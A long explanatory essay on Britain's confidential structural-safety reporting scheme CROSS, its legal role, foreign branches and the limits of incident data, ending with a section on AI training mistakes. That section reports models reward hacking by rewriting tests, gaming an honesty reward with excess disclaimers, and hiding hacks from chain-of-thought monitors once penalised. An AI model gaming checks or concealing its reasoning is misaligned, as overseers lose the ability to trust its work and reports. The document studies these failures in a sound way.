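John Carpenter, a structural engineer whom Apps interviewed, says independent checking has also become less common. Early in Carpenter's career, an experienced colleague known as a "passer" would question designers about their decisions before the firm released a design. Carpenter blames price competition for the loss of independent site supervision. Lawrence estimates that having a second firm check the plans independently would add less than 1% to construction costs. Such checks would catch some errors and give more engineers a chance to notice errors that several firms make.

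Large developers may now have even better evidence than peer reviewers. An engineer who spoke to Apps anonymously said these developers had been systematically assessing their buildings and finding places where designers had underestimated the forces, but were keeping the results "well under wraps". A developer with dozens of buildings can compare the work of many designers. It may also have to pay for the repairs, which gives it a strong reason not to disclose what it finds.

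## Who runs the scheme, in Britain and abroad

Developers that have found weak slabs in their own buildings and engineers who have made mistakes will share what they know only with an organisation they trust. The host of a confidential scheme must keep names secret and understand the reports' technical content. It also needs enough money to pay staff year after year, and should have no power to punish the people who write to it.

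Few organisations meet all these conditions. A building regulator has money and technical staff, but it can also prosecute. An insurer would benefit greatly from knowing which mistakes are common, but it also sets each firm's premiums. In American aviation, the regulator gave the work to NASA, which does not discipline pilots. Structural engineers in Britain relied on their professional institutions to run the scheme.

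### The institutions and what they can offer

The Institution of Fire Engineers (IFE) joined ICE and IStructE in supporting CROSS in 2021. According to IStructE's *CROSS-UK named as the official Voluntary Occurrence Reporting System for building safety* (2025), ICE has 97,000 members, IStructE over 29,000 and IFE more than 15,000. CROSS can therefore recruit experts from a large pool. Its panel members work without pay, and staff and consultants process the reports.

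IStructE's *Structural Safety plans expansion* (2020) lists HSE as a third funder alongside the institutions. HSE can prosecute construction firms, and it was helping to pay for CROSS before the scheme had any statutory role. Soane told International Fire and Safety Journal that the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) and Engineers Australia had also helped to fund and promote it.

The institutions can also punish engineers. In November 2026 IStructE reported that it had suspended one member for two years and given another a severe reprimand. An engineer who admits a serious error to CROSS is telling a scheme that partly belongs to the body that could suspend them, and has to trust the designated persons not to pass their name to the institution.

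### The Hackitt review

Judith Hackitt led the government's review after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people. Recommendation 1.4c of the final report was that CROSS "should be extended and strengthened to cover all engineering safety concerns".

The housing ministry paid for the expansion. Part of the money went on a new website, which CROSS planned after a workshop, an online survey and interviews with people in design, construction and building operations. CROSS hoped the site would help it process reports faster and bring in more and better ones. Martin Powell, then chief executive of IStructE, said in IStructE's *CROSS expands its remit to include reporting on fire safety* (2021) that the "acid test" would be whether the industry contributed reports and used them.

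The result is narrower than Hackitt's wording, since "all engineering safety concerns" could also include lifts, gas and electrical systems.

### The statutory role

Section 8 of the *Building Safety Act 2022*, which requires the regulator to arrange for a voluntary reporting system, came fully into force on 1 April 2023. CROSS-UK began running the system on an interim basis that month. Livesey had written two months earlier that the government had already invested significantly in CROSS with this role in mind.

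In July 2025, after a competitive tender, the regulator confirmed CROSS-UK as the operator until at least 2028. The announcement does not give the value of the contract or name any other bidders.

The role formally covers only England, because the regulator has no powers elsewhere. But engineers and building products cross the borders freely, so the regulator obtained consent from the Scottish and Welsh governments for the system to operate in their countries too. The system does not cover Northern Ireland.

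The Building Safety Regulator was part of HSE when it made the appointment. On 27 January 2026 it became a separate body under the housing ministry, according to *BSR becomes standalone body in landmark step towards single construction regulator* (2026). The move is a step towards the single construction regulator that the Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended, so CROSS-UK may answer to another body before its appointment ends.

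### The duty to report

Hackitt also recommended mandatory occurrence reporting, the legal duty to tell the regulator about certain dangers in higher-risk buildings. It differs from confidential reporting in almost every way.

| | Mandatory reporting | Voluntary reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Principal designers, principal contractors and those accountable for occupied buildings | Anyone |
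| Which buildings | Higher-risk buildings in England | Any building or other structure in England, Scotland or Wales |
| What they report | Structural or fire dangers that could kill or seriously injure a significant number of people | Any structural or fire safety concern, near miss or success |
| Deadline | A notice as soon as possible and a full report within 10 calendar days | None |
| Penalty for silence | Prosecution | None |
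| Who learns the reporter's name | The regulator | A few CROSS staff |
| Reports received | No total appears to be public | More than 100 between March 2021 and February 2023 |

The duty to report applies even if someone removes the danger immediately. *Submitting mandatory occurrence notices and reports* gives the example of a miscalculated load discovered during construction. The only exception is for a principal contractor who corrects a fault in ongoing work, if the fault was unlikely to endanger many people.

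The eight-storey building with columns missing from its drawings would probably qualify if the mistake were discovered in England today and the building contained at least two homes. The slab in Report 886 would not qualify, because it was in a house. Most buildings that structural engineers work on are below the threshold, so CROSS is the only one of the two channels available for them.

An ordinary engineer working on a higher-risk building has no duty to report to the regulator. *Operating a mandatory occurrence reporting system* requires the principal designer and principal contractor to set up a system through which people working on the project can report to them. They then decide whether the problem is serious enough to pass on to the regulator. An engineer who thinks the principal designer made the mistake can report it to the principal contractor, although the two may share one system.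 *Mandatory Occurrence Reporting*, a 2022 government factsheet that is now withdrawn, presented whistleblowing as an option when duty-holders did not comply, and said that the government intended to give legal protection to workers who went directly to the regulator.

People who report under the duty also get a protection that people who write to CROSS do not. Under section 87 of the *Building Safety Act 2022*, which took full effect in January 2024, prosecutors generally cannot use what an accountable person has reported about an occupied building as evidence against that person. They can in a few cases, such as a prosecution for giving the regulator false information. The ban does not cover civil claims or stop prosecutors from using the report against somebody else, such as the designer. An accountable person who has no reasonable excuse for failing to report can be fined.

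The regulator charges nothing for receiving a report, but it recovers the cost of any investigation that follows. An owner who is unsure whether a crack is serious enough to report therefore has a financial reason to decide that it is not.

### How well the duty works

The Act requires the regulator to publish a yearly report on the information it receives this way, according to *The regulator and its functions*. No total appears to be public, so nobody outside the regulator can tell whether owners are complying. The duty covers many buildings, with 13,075 higher-risk buildings registered in late August 2025, according to the Building Safety Regulator's evidence to Parliament.

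The same evidence gives some reason for doubt. Owners must satisfy the regulator that they manage structural and fire risks properly and have a system for reporting incidents. By that date the regulator had assessed 346 applications and refused 268 (77%). Some owners had not properly assessed the risks, and a small number had not considered structural failure at all. An owner who has never thought about structural failure is unlikely to recognise a reportable defect. But the regulator started with the tallest buildings and those with known risk factors, so the refusal rate may be lower for other buildings.

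Other engineers could also learn from mandatory reports. The official form, described in *Submit a mandatory occurrence notice and report*, covers what caused the problem, how someone discovered it and anything others should learn from it. CROSS asks much the same questions and publishes the answers case by case, whereas the Act requires only a yearly report from the regulator.

Wales has its own version of the duty. The Welsh Government (2026) tells principal designers and contractors to report to the building control authority, which is usually the local council. If each council receives only a few reports, it will struggle to notice a mistake that several firms are making. CROSS can notice such a mistake more easily because it receives voluntary reports from both countries.

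### Whether public money threatens independence

The Building Safety Regulator can prosecute and also decides who runs the voluntary reporting system. It could misuse that position by trying to learn who sent a report or by influencing what CROSS publishes.

The first risk is fairly small. The Building Safety Regulator describes the voluntary system as completely separate from enforcement, and CROSS could hand over very little about old cases because it destroys identifying details. But some engineers may trust the scheme less now that the regulator's name appears beside its own. The official role may also increase trust by making CROSS better known and more respectable to employers.

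Influence over publication would be harder to detect. CROSS sometimes criticises official guidance. One reporter, for example, was concerned that tall buildings made of cross-laminated timber (layers of wood glued together) could collapse in a fire. The expert panel agreed that following the government's fire safety guidance would not necessarily make such a building comply with the law. CROSS published this before it took on the statutory role. The regulator has been responsible for updating that guidance since April 2023, so if CROSS published a similar report today, it would be criticising the organisation that decides whether to renew its appointment.

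Nothing suggests that CROSS has softened or held back a report for this reason. The panel members are volunteers whose income does not depend on the contract, and they would probably object if staff altered their comments. The institutions ran CROSS for nearly 18 years without a statutory role and could presumably do so again, though perhaps on a smaller scale.

IStructE says the operator must be independent of the regulator and the government, but section 8 of the Act does not use the word "independent" or specify who should pay. A future regulator could give the work to a cheaper operator with no standing among engineers. Reporters would then have to decide again whether to trust the people receiving their names.

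Doing without public money has its own cost, as the American branch shows.

### The branches abroad

Soane wanted a worldwide network of schemes that shared their reports, because engineers in one country often repeat mistakes that have already caused failures in another. Efforts to build this network have had uneven results so far.

| Scheme | Started | Host | Known output | Latest sign of activity |
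|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROSS-UK | 2005 | ICE and IStructE, with IFE | Over 1,000 reports | November 2026 |
| CROSS-AUS (Australasia) | 2018 | CROSS-AUS Ltd | 12 newsletters by November 2024 | Probably April 2026 |
| CROSS-US | 2019 | Structural Engineering Institute of ASCE | Over two dozen reports by July 2021 | 2024 |
| South African branch | By 2019 | Unclear | Unknown | 2020 |
| German branch | Planned for 2019 | Unclear | None known | None |
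| CROSFALL (India) | Unclear | Indian Association of Structural Engineers | Unknown | Unclear |

### Australasia

IStructE's members in Australia started the Australasian branch. Australians visited the CROSS website more than people from any other country except Britain, and the institution's regional group took this as a sign of demand. According to IStructE's *Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety “CROSS-AUS” launches in Adelaide* (2018), Soane and a colleague from the British scheme helped the group set up the branch, which opened on 26 September 2018. IStructE's programme for the *Global safety, sustainability and resilience conference* lists Colin Caprani, one of the founders, as a director of CROSS-AUS Ltd.

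The branch expanded to New Zealand in 2020. Engineering New Zealand says that it and the country's Structural Engineering Society (SESOC) became supporters that year.

CROSS-AUS has published newsletters at a steady pace. *Development of CROSS in Australasia* lists five between December 2018 and May 2021, about one every seven months. The twelfth came out on 28 November 2024, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *CROSS-AUS addresses structural safety with latest newsletter*, so the average gap after May 2021 shortened to about six months.

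International Fire and Safety Journal's *Communication in structural safety* describes an issue containing four new safety reports, in which poor communication between designers and builders was a recurring problem. If four reports per issue is typical, the branch publishes about seven a year. SESOC's (2026) April journal includes a CROSS report, which suggests the branch is still active, although the contents page does not show whether the report came from Australasia or Britain.

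### The United States

Glenn Bell and Andrew Herrmann, who have each been president of an engineering body, started CROSS-US in 2019. It belongs to the Structural Engineering Institute (SEI), which is part of ASCE and has more than 30,000 members. SEI provided the initial funding, and Bell hoped that government agencies with an interest in structural failures would later sponsor the scheme.

CROSS-US had received 12 usable reports by April 2020, according to ENR's *CROSS-US Calls for Input on Keeping Structures Safe During Pauses*. Seven were about failures, two about construction quality, two about other incidents or safety concerns, and one about an ethical dilemma. The first newsletter contained five reports, including one on the highly publicized 1978 collapse of the Hartford Coliseum roof. Much of what CROSS-US published at that stage was about structures that had already collapsed,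 although confidential reporting is most useful before a collapse.

Bell told ASCE (2021) that CROSS-US had published more than two dozen reports by July 2021. In a similar period, from March 2021 to February 2023, CROSS-UK received more than 100. The United States has about five times as many people, so the British rate per head was around 20 times higher. The comparison is unfair to CROSS-US because it includes only the reports that scheme published, but all those CROSS-UK received, and because CROSS-US was new while CROSS-UK was established. Bell said that trust had built up gradually in Britain too.

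The Australasian branch is a better comparison, since it is almost as new as CROSS-US. Its estimated seven reports a year come from a population of about 31 million. CROSS-US published about 12 a year from a population of over 330 million, roughly a sixth of the Australasian rate per head.

No later American total appears to be public. ASCE's *Forensic Engineering Division*, a web page that advertises a congress in November 2024, still presents CROSS-US and invites people to read its latest reports. This does not show how many reports the branch now receives, or whether it received any in 2026.

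### Why Americans report less

The American profession is large enough to support a scheme. SEI alone has about as many members as IStructE has across 112 countries. But few SEI members seem to have heard of the American branch in its first year. In April 2020 it had about 330 subscribers, equal to roughly 1% of SEI's membership.

Herrmann blames insurers and lawyers for discouraging American engineers from talking about mistakes. British engineers also worry about doing so, but American court procedure gives engineers there more reason to worry. In a US federal case, a lawyer can usually subpoena documents from a third party without first asking a judge, and the third party then has to comply or object. In England and Wales, the lawyer has to persuade a judge to order disclosure.

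CROSS-US purges submissions after publication. It also refuses to deal with ongoing legal cases, which reduces the risk of a subpoena but means it misses some information. A serious structural failure often leads to a lawsuit, and by the time the case ends, the engineers may have moved on or signed a settlement that forbids them to discuss it.

American engineers may also see less benefit in reporting. According to *CROSS Influence on Codes and Standards of Practice* (2022), the federal government cannot enforce a national building code. The states have that authority, many of them delegate it to local governments, and numerous private organisations write the standards. An English engineer who reports a gap in official guidance can reasonably hope that one regulator will read about it, while an American may have to wait for several committees and many local authorities to act.

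Professional requirements also differ. Livesey wrote that IStructE, IFE and other British bodies were making awareness of CROSS part of their members' continuing training, for example by having them read reports or subscribe to the newsletter. Herrmann praised the British arrangement, and Bell hoped that American engineers would one day earn training credit for studying CROSS material. Both described sharing information as an ethical obligation, though engineers do not have to agree with that view to hold a licence.

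CROSS-US also has less help. IStructE describes a volunteer executive committee that manages the budget and strategy and a volunteer panel that comments on reports. In 2020 the panel had 12 members, including engineers, lawyers and a code official. The branch had no paid staff, and Herrmann was appealing for more volunteers. Volunteers who handle reports in their spare hours have little time left to visit firms and persuade them to take part, which is what a new scheme needs most. This could explain much of the gap with Britain, but the Australasian branch is also small, so legal fears and divided authority probably matter too.

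### Plans that faded, and India's separate scheme

In 2019 Bell wrote that a South African branch already existed and Germany expected to launch one that year. In April 2020 ENR still listed the South African branch as the network's second member, after Britain. *The Formation, Development, and Future of CROSS* (2022) names only the American and Australasian schemes as current branches abroad. The South African branch had probably stopped by then, and the German one does not seem to have opened. Neither group appears to have publicly explained why.

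The Indian Association of Structural Engineers publishes *CROSFALL*, a newsletter of lessons from structural failures, near misses and safety concerns. *CROSFALL* acknowledges CROSS as its inspiration but states that the two have no connection.

The procedure closely follows the British one, except that lawyers read a report only when the editors think it necessary. This saves money and time, but the editors have to recognise a legal problem without a lawyer's help.

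The Indian panel may recommend changes to codes and standards. The association plans to send the newsletter every quarter to its members and others on its mailing list. An engineer in India can report a mistake under much the same promise of confidentiality as in Britain, but to an organisation that is separate from the CROSS network and its linked databases.

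## What the reports show and how much they miss

The British scheme has by far the largest collection of reports in the CROSS network. Its reports are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes engineers make, but not of how often they make them.

### Twenty years of reports

CROSS does not appear to publish a running total, and the available figures are hard to reconcile. Soane put the number of reports at 1,000 by December 2020, or about 65 a year. About 100 arrived between March 2021 and February 2023, or just over 50 a year. At that pace the total would have passed 1,200 by mid-2025, yet International Fire and Safety Journal reported that the scheme's anniversary statement still gave "more than 1,000 reports and alerts". CROSS may be rounding down, or it may sometimes count submissions and sometimes published reports.

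According to ENR, the reports published by April 2020 were split equally between design, construction and the life of the finished structure. Livesey lists four themes that recur across all of them: poor communication, poor checking, too little spending on maintenance, and gaps in competence.

Glenn Bell of the American branch drew up a longer list of 24 causes of failure from CROSS material, with a top ten. Seven of the ten concern how people organise their work, such as managers not making quality a priority or the designer losing touch with the project once construction starts. The other three are failed connections, structures with no second path for the load if one part gives way, and deterioration. Computer modelling errors are among the 24 but not in the top ten. ICE sorted 20 reports under five headings for the anniversary and gave software one of them, so the ranking of themes depends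 partly on who does the sorting.

Recent reports fit the same themes. In 2025 a reporter raised concerns that an unqualified person had been appointed to inspect roads and tunnels because of staff shortages. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) describes a design program whose database held wrong data for a steel section, so any engineer who chose that section would use the wrong data. CROSS's *Potential misapplication of shear enhancement in crane base design guidance* (2026) concerns a worked example in published guidance that relied on the extra shear strength concrete can have close to a support. The reporter thought this might not be appropriate in the circumstances.

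### Why the counts are not failure rates

The number of reports about a type of error depends on how many errors people make, how many they notice, and how many of those they report. An equal split of reports between design, construction and use therefore does not mean that the three stages are equally dangerous. Nobody knows the actual reporting rates, but if engineers reported one design error in 100 and site staff reported one construction error in 1,000, equal numbers of reports would mean ten times as many construction errors as design errors.

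Publicity also affects how many reports CROSS receives on a subject. A third of the reports in the two years after the 2021 relaunch concerned fire, according to Livesey, but CROSS had only just begun to invite reports about fire. Several people wrote in about RAAC after learning from the 2019 alert that CROSS was interested.

Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many structures there are. Twenty reports of dangerous balconies would be much more alarming if Britain had 1,000 balconies than if it had a million, but nobody keeps a count of them.

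Soane acknowledged in 2020 that the statistics "do not necessarily represent the state of the industry", but expected them to become more representative as reports accumulated. This is only partly right, because more reports reduce the effect of chance but do not correct for who chooses to report. If site staff are less willing to report than designers, they will still be underrepresented in a larger set of reports.

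Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) point out in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* that regulators in England have used incident reports to assess how safe hospitals are. This can mislead, because in Edmondson's study of drug errors, the units with the most detected errors were probably the most open about them.

### The chance that a shared defect comes to light

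Even a scheme that receives few reports can detect a defect if enough buildings share it. As an illustration, take 500 buildings with the same hidden defect. In each building there is a 5% chance that someone notices it, and 2% of the people who notice it report it. The chance of a report from any one building is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

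If 20% of finders report, the chance from each building rises to 0.01, and the chance of at least one report becomes

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

About 25 people would find the defect in either case. With the lower reporting rate, the most likely outcome is that they each deal with their own building and none of them reports the defect to CROSS.

One report may look like an isolated lapse, so the chance of receiving two is also worth knowing.

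| Buildings with the defect | Reports received | If 2% of finders report | If 20% of finders report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | At least one | 39% | 99% |
| 500 | At least two | 9% | 96% |
| 50 | At least one | 5% | 39% |
| 50 | At least two | 0.1% | 9% |

CROSS is therefore much better suited to finding common mistakes than rare ones. Better inspection would help as much as more willing reporters, because raising the chance of noticing a mistake from 5% to 50% has the same effect as raising the reporting rate from 2% to 20%.

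These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that each finder decides independently whether to report. In practice, one owner may have dozens of the buildings and tell all its engineers to keep quiet, which makes the chance of receiving no reports higher than the table shows. But a peer reviewer who sees many designs, like the one who wrote Report 1301, can reveal a pattern with a single report.

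### The accident pyramid

Soane's talks often included a pyramid diagram credited to ASRS, with deaths at the top and injuries, incidents and normal operations in the layers below. Regulators deal with the top, while CROSS looks lower down for precursors, smaller events that could warn of a disaster.

The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who had worked in insurance and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody, and that all three had the same causes.

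The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Wet floors might cause most minor injuries in a factory while falling loads cause most deaths, in which case mopping the floors would save few lives. Heinrich's original data are not available, so nobody can check the ratio. The 1980 edition of the book, which had two co-authors, rejected the idea of common causes.

*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) tested that second claim on 240 events at one British railway company. The events ranged from near misses to deaths, and some came from drivers' confidential reports to CIRAS. Wright coded each event for 21 possible causes and compared how often each cause appeared at three levels of severity. Only three causes differed significantly: training, procedures, and errors due to lack of knowledge. Wright called this "qualified support" for the theory. However,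 a sample this small could hide real differences, and two of the three exceptions, training and knowledge, resemble the gaps in competence often reported to CROSS.

In a much larger study, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed more than 27,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether small events predict deaths. Mine operators must report certain events, such as roof falls and fires, even if nobody is hurt. Each additional event raised the odds of a death at the same mine the following year by 8%. But large mines have more accidents of every sort, and the increase shrank to 2% when the researchers allowed for hours worked and other types of incident. A permanently disabling injury still raised the odds by 37%, while less serious injuries no longer had a significant effect.

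Some evidence also goes against the theory that minor and serious injuries have the same causes. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals, reports that over a decade the rates of serious injury and death fell much more slowly than the rate of minor injuries. If they all had the same causes, the same precautions should have reduced them together. Underreporting may explain part of the gap, since an employer can leave a cut hand out of the records more easily than a death.

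The pyramid theory, which holds that minor incidents and serious accidents share the same causes, fits structural design errors better than workplace injuries. Leaving columns off a drawing is the same mistake whether a checker finds it or a floor collapses. Likewise, the airline crew that narrowly missed a mountain near Washington in 1974 had misunderstood the same instruction as the crew that hit it six weeks later. But a corroded streetlight is poor evidence about the safety of tower blocks. The theory therefore gives CROSS a good reason to collect reports of serious errors caught in time, but a weaker reason to collect reports of every minor defect.

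Soane has also claimed more for precursors than the evidence supports. Soane (2018) compared the Edinburgh school collapse, the Grenfell Tower fire and the sudden collapse of City Gates, a steel-framed building, in *Structural-Safety*. A table in the paper showed that CROSS reports had already raised the same issues, such as the client's role, subcontractors and lack of supervision. These headings are so broad that they would fit many projects that ended well.

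Soane (2019), in *Building a Safer Future*, listed three precursors of the Grenfell fire: fires at Lakanal House in London in 2009, a Melbourne tower in 2014 and a Dubai hotel in 2015. All three were public, and anyone responsible for cladding could have read about them, so a lack of reports cannot be the main reason nobody prevented the Grenfell fire.

### Checking reports against hospital records

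Nobody seems to have searched a random sample of building designs for errors and then checked how many of those errors had been reported to CROSS. Researchers have done the equivalent in hospitals, where they can search patients' records for harm that nobody reported.

*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) used a review of 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals. Doctors had found 498 adverse events in the records, meaning injuries caused by the care and not by the illness. The researchers looked for each one in the hospitals' incident reports, complaints and legal claims. They found only 18 (3.6%), of which staff had reported ten. Staff filed more than 5,500 incident reports that year, but most were about other things.

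This comparison is a little unfair to the staff. Some of the injuries were unavoidable, and reviewers deliberately included many patients who had died. The events that staff reported were also more preventable, on average, than those that patients complained about, so the staff reports were more useful for learning.

American hospitals have become better at capturing harm to patients. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) estimated in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* that incident reporting systems captured 14% of harm to patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Its 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, estimated that hospitals missed about half. The newer figure is based on 266 events among patients discharged in October 2018, according to Advisory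 Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). It also counts events as captured if hospitals found them through other surveillance systems, so voluntary reporting may have improved less than the two figures suggest.

Staff had not regarded many of the missed events as harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* identified 15 events that hospitals knew about and were legally required to report to outside authorities, of which they reported five.

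Some kinds of event are more likely to go unreported than others. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Sari, Sheldon and Cracknell, 2007) compared reports with case notes for 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital. *Incident reporting and patient safety*, an editorial on that study, concluded that local systems were poor at identifying incidents, "particularly those involving harm". *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) also states that American hospital staff under-report higher-risk incidents.

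Something similar could easily happen with structures, because the most serious errors are the most likely to end in a lawsuit. But the hospital percentages do not apply to CROSS, because many people observe each patient and a nurse reports to an employer through a system on the ward. Few people ever look closely at the steel inside a slab, and those who do must write to an outside organisation that some have never heard of.

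### Whether reporting prevents accidents

Finding hazards is only useful if somebody removes them. HHS OIG found that staff in American hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and that even fewer led to improvements. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed the research in *How effective are incident-reporting systems for improving patient safety?* and found that reporting had helped to improve how hospitals deliver care. But they found little evidence that it identified hazards better than other methods. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, a survey of surgeons, notes that little research has measured whether reporting reduces harm.

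Seferian and colleagues are trying to improve on this with a scheme in which the nurses on a ward help choose one type of drug error to concentrate on, learn to write more useful reports about it, and hear what managers will do. Early tests on three wards showed that the method was practical and that nurses liked it. The team then began a trial that randomly assigned 20 nursing units to the new method or the usual one, which should give much better evidence than the before-and-after comparisons common in this field.

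No comparable study seems to exist for aviation or structures. ASRS was open to pilots across the United States, which left no obvious group to compare them with. For structures, the main difficulty is that collapses are rare. If Britain had four serious collapses a year without CROSS and three with it, a decade would bring about 40 collapses without the scheme and about 30 with it. Chance alone typically moves totals of this size up or down by five or six, so a researcher comparing the two decades could not be confident that CROSS had made a difference. Building codes and the number of buildings would also have changed between the two decades.

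Livesey accepted in 2023 that changes in safety were hard to measure in the short term, and said that CROSS had joined a pilot project on how to measure them. According to Hazards Forum, CROSS also had a research proposal under way with the Thomas Ashton Institute in 2025. Neither appears to have led to a published estimate of accidents prevented.

### The same lessons for twenty years

A sceptic can make a good case against CROSS from its own publications. If publishing lessons were enough to teach them, some of the recurring topics should have faded by now. Soane wrote in IStructE's magazine in 2018 that the core topics had remained "remarkably similar" since 2005 and that engineers had to keep relearning the lessons. In 2025 Livesey wrote that the same themes occurred "again and again". In a 2016 report, a building control officer described a recurring calculation error that turned out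 to come from a flaw in design software, and the wrong steel data in the 2026 report was also a software fault. SCOSS was already studying the misuse of computer programs in the 1980s.

CROSS can also be slow to act on reports. It had received many about balconies since 2005 but did not publish its alert until February 2022. In other cases the danger was already known. A school roof had fallen before the RAAC alert, and the institutions and large firms knew about weak transfer slabs before Report 1301 appeared.

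The same themes could keep recurring in CROSS reports even if engineers made each mistake half as often as before, so their recurrence is weaker evidence than it seems that the profession ignores the reports. Poor communication would probably top the list in any industry at any time. New engineers enter the profession every year and can make the same mistakes as their predecessors. CROSS also never hears from designers who correct a drawing after reading about a cracked slab.

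Defenders of the scheme can also point to its low running cost, which Hazards Forum puts at about £750,000 a year. If a serious collapse cost £30 million in rebuilding, rehousing and compensation, before counting any deaths, CROSS would pay for itself by preventing one every 40 years, even if it missed most errors. Soane wrote in 2015 that most of the events in the reports would not otherwise have been published, so without the scheme a useful warning among them might never have reached other engineers.

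This argument shows that CROSS could easily be worth the money, but not that it has been. It leaves out the unpaid time of the expert panel and the cost to owners of inspecting roofs that turn out to be sound. Without evidence of a disaster prevented, the same argument would justify almost any cheap safety scheme, including a useless one. The closest documented case is the RAAC roof that fell in 2024 without harming anyone, after an engineer had rated it a critical risk, though the alert was only partly responsible for that outcome.

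A professional institution or regulator could settle part of the dispute by choosing recent building designs at random and paying engineers to check them. The English hospital study recommended a similar approach for health services, with regular reviews of samples of patients' records, according to the University of York. If the engineers checked 200 transfer slabs and found the same error in 20, they could estimate that about 10% of such designs contained it, give or take four percentage points. Repeating the check five years later would show whether engineers were making the error less often.

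## AI training mistakes and where they are reported now

A training mistake is an error in training an AI model, such as attaching a reward or penalty to the wrong thing. Like missing steel in a slab, it can go unnoticed in a finished product for months. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed training mistakes in 2026, though no law appears to have required them to.

### How training by reward can go wrong

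A model such as Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then improve it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Developers call each attempt an episode, and the task, its tools and its scoring rule together an environment.

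The score only approximates what the developer wants. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program, and the score is the share of tests the program then passes. The model can fix the fault, or it can rewrite the tests so that they all pass. If the scoring code does not detect the rewritten tests, both approaches earn full marks and training encourages both. Earning a reward without doing the assigned task is called reward hacking.

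Recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. People can read it, and when a model is going to rewrite the tests, the plan often appears there. In March 2025 OpenAI described a monitor that read a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI also reported that during training the model had found two hacks that worked in nearly all its environments.

Developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought out of the scoring. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point, while an honest attempt succeeds half the time and averages 0.5. Someone then adds a 1-point penalty to discourage shortcuts, but the code applies it whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

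| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut and does not mention it | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, the model earns the most reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. The developer sees fewer mentions of shortcuts and may conclude that the penalty is working.

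### The penalty that reached a model's reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a very similar mistake at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google's staff later returned to it to estimate the effects of such a penalty.

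During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

These figures can be combined if the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in hacks. For every 1,000 hacks at the start there would then be 1,260 at the end, of which

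unmentioned at the start = 1,000 × 0.112 = 112

unmentioned at the end = 1,260 × 0.364 ≈ 459

Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while the hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only 10%, from 888 to about 801. Open hacking therefore probably declined by less than the 61% drop in vocabulary suggests. The model may have described its shortcuts in fewer or milder words.

In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but the runs were small, and the effect in a full-sized run could be larger or smaller. Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

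### Mistakes that showed in a model's behaviour

In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff saw it leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The model had carried the habit over from training environments that did mention one. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, returned to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

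This is the recent disclosure closest to a CROSS near miss, because staff recognised the problem and corrected it before release. Anthropic published the account on 31 August, about six months later.

A mistake can also be easy to see but take a long time to explain. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often, according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. OpenAI was not very concerned. By the release of GPT-5.4 in March, the words had become even more common, and some users complained that goblins came up in almost every conversation. A second internal analysis found that the words were concentrated in answers to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality.

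OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' habit of using words like "goblin" to a reward signal that favoured them. Finding the cause took about four months, and by then OpenAI had begun to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. The words did no harm, but the same delay would matter much more if a reward accidentally favoured something dangerous.

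### Mistakes that left no obvious sign

Anthropic also mistakenly exposed a model's reasoning to its scoring code, on a larger scale than in Google's run. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reported that a technical error gave the scoring code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to three areas: operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

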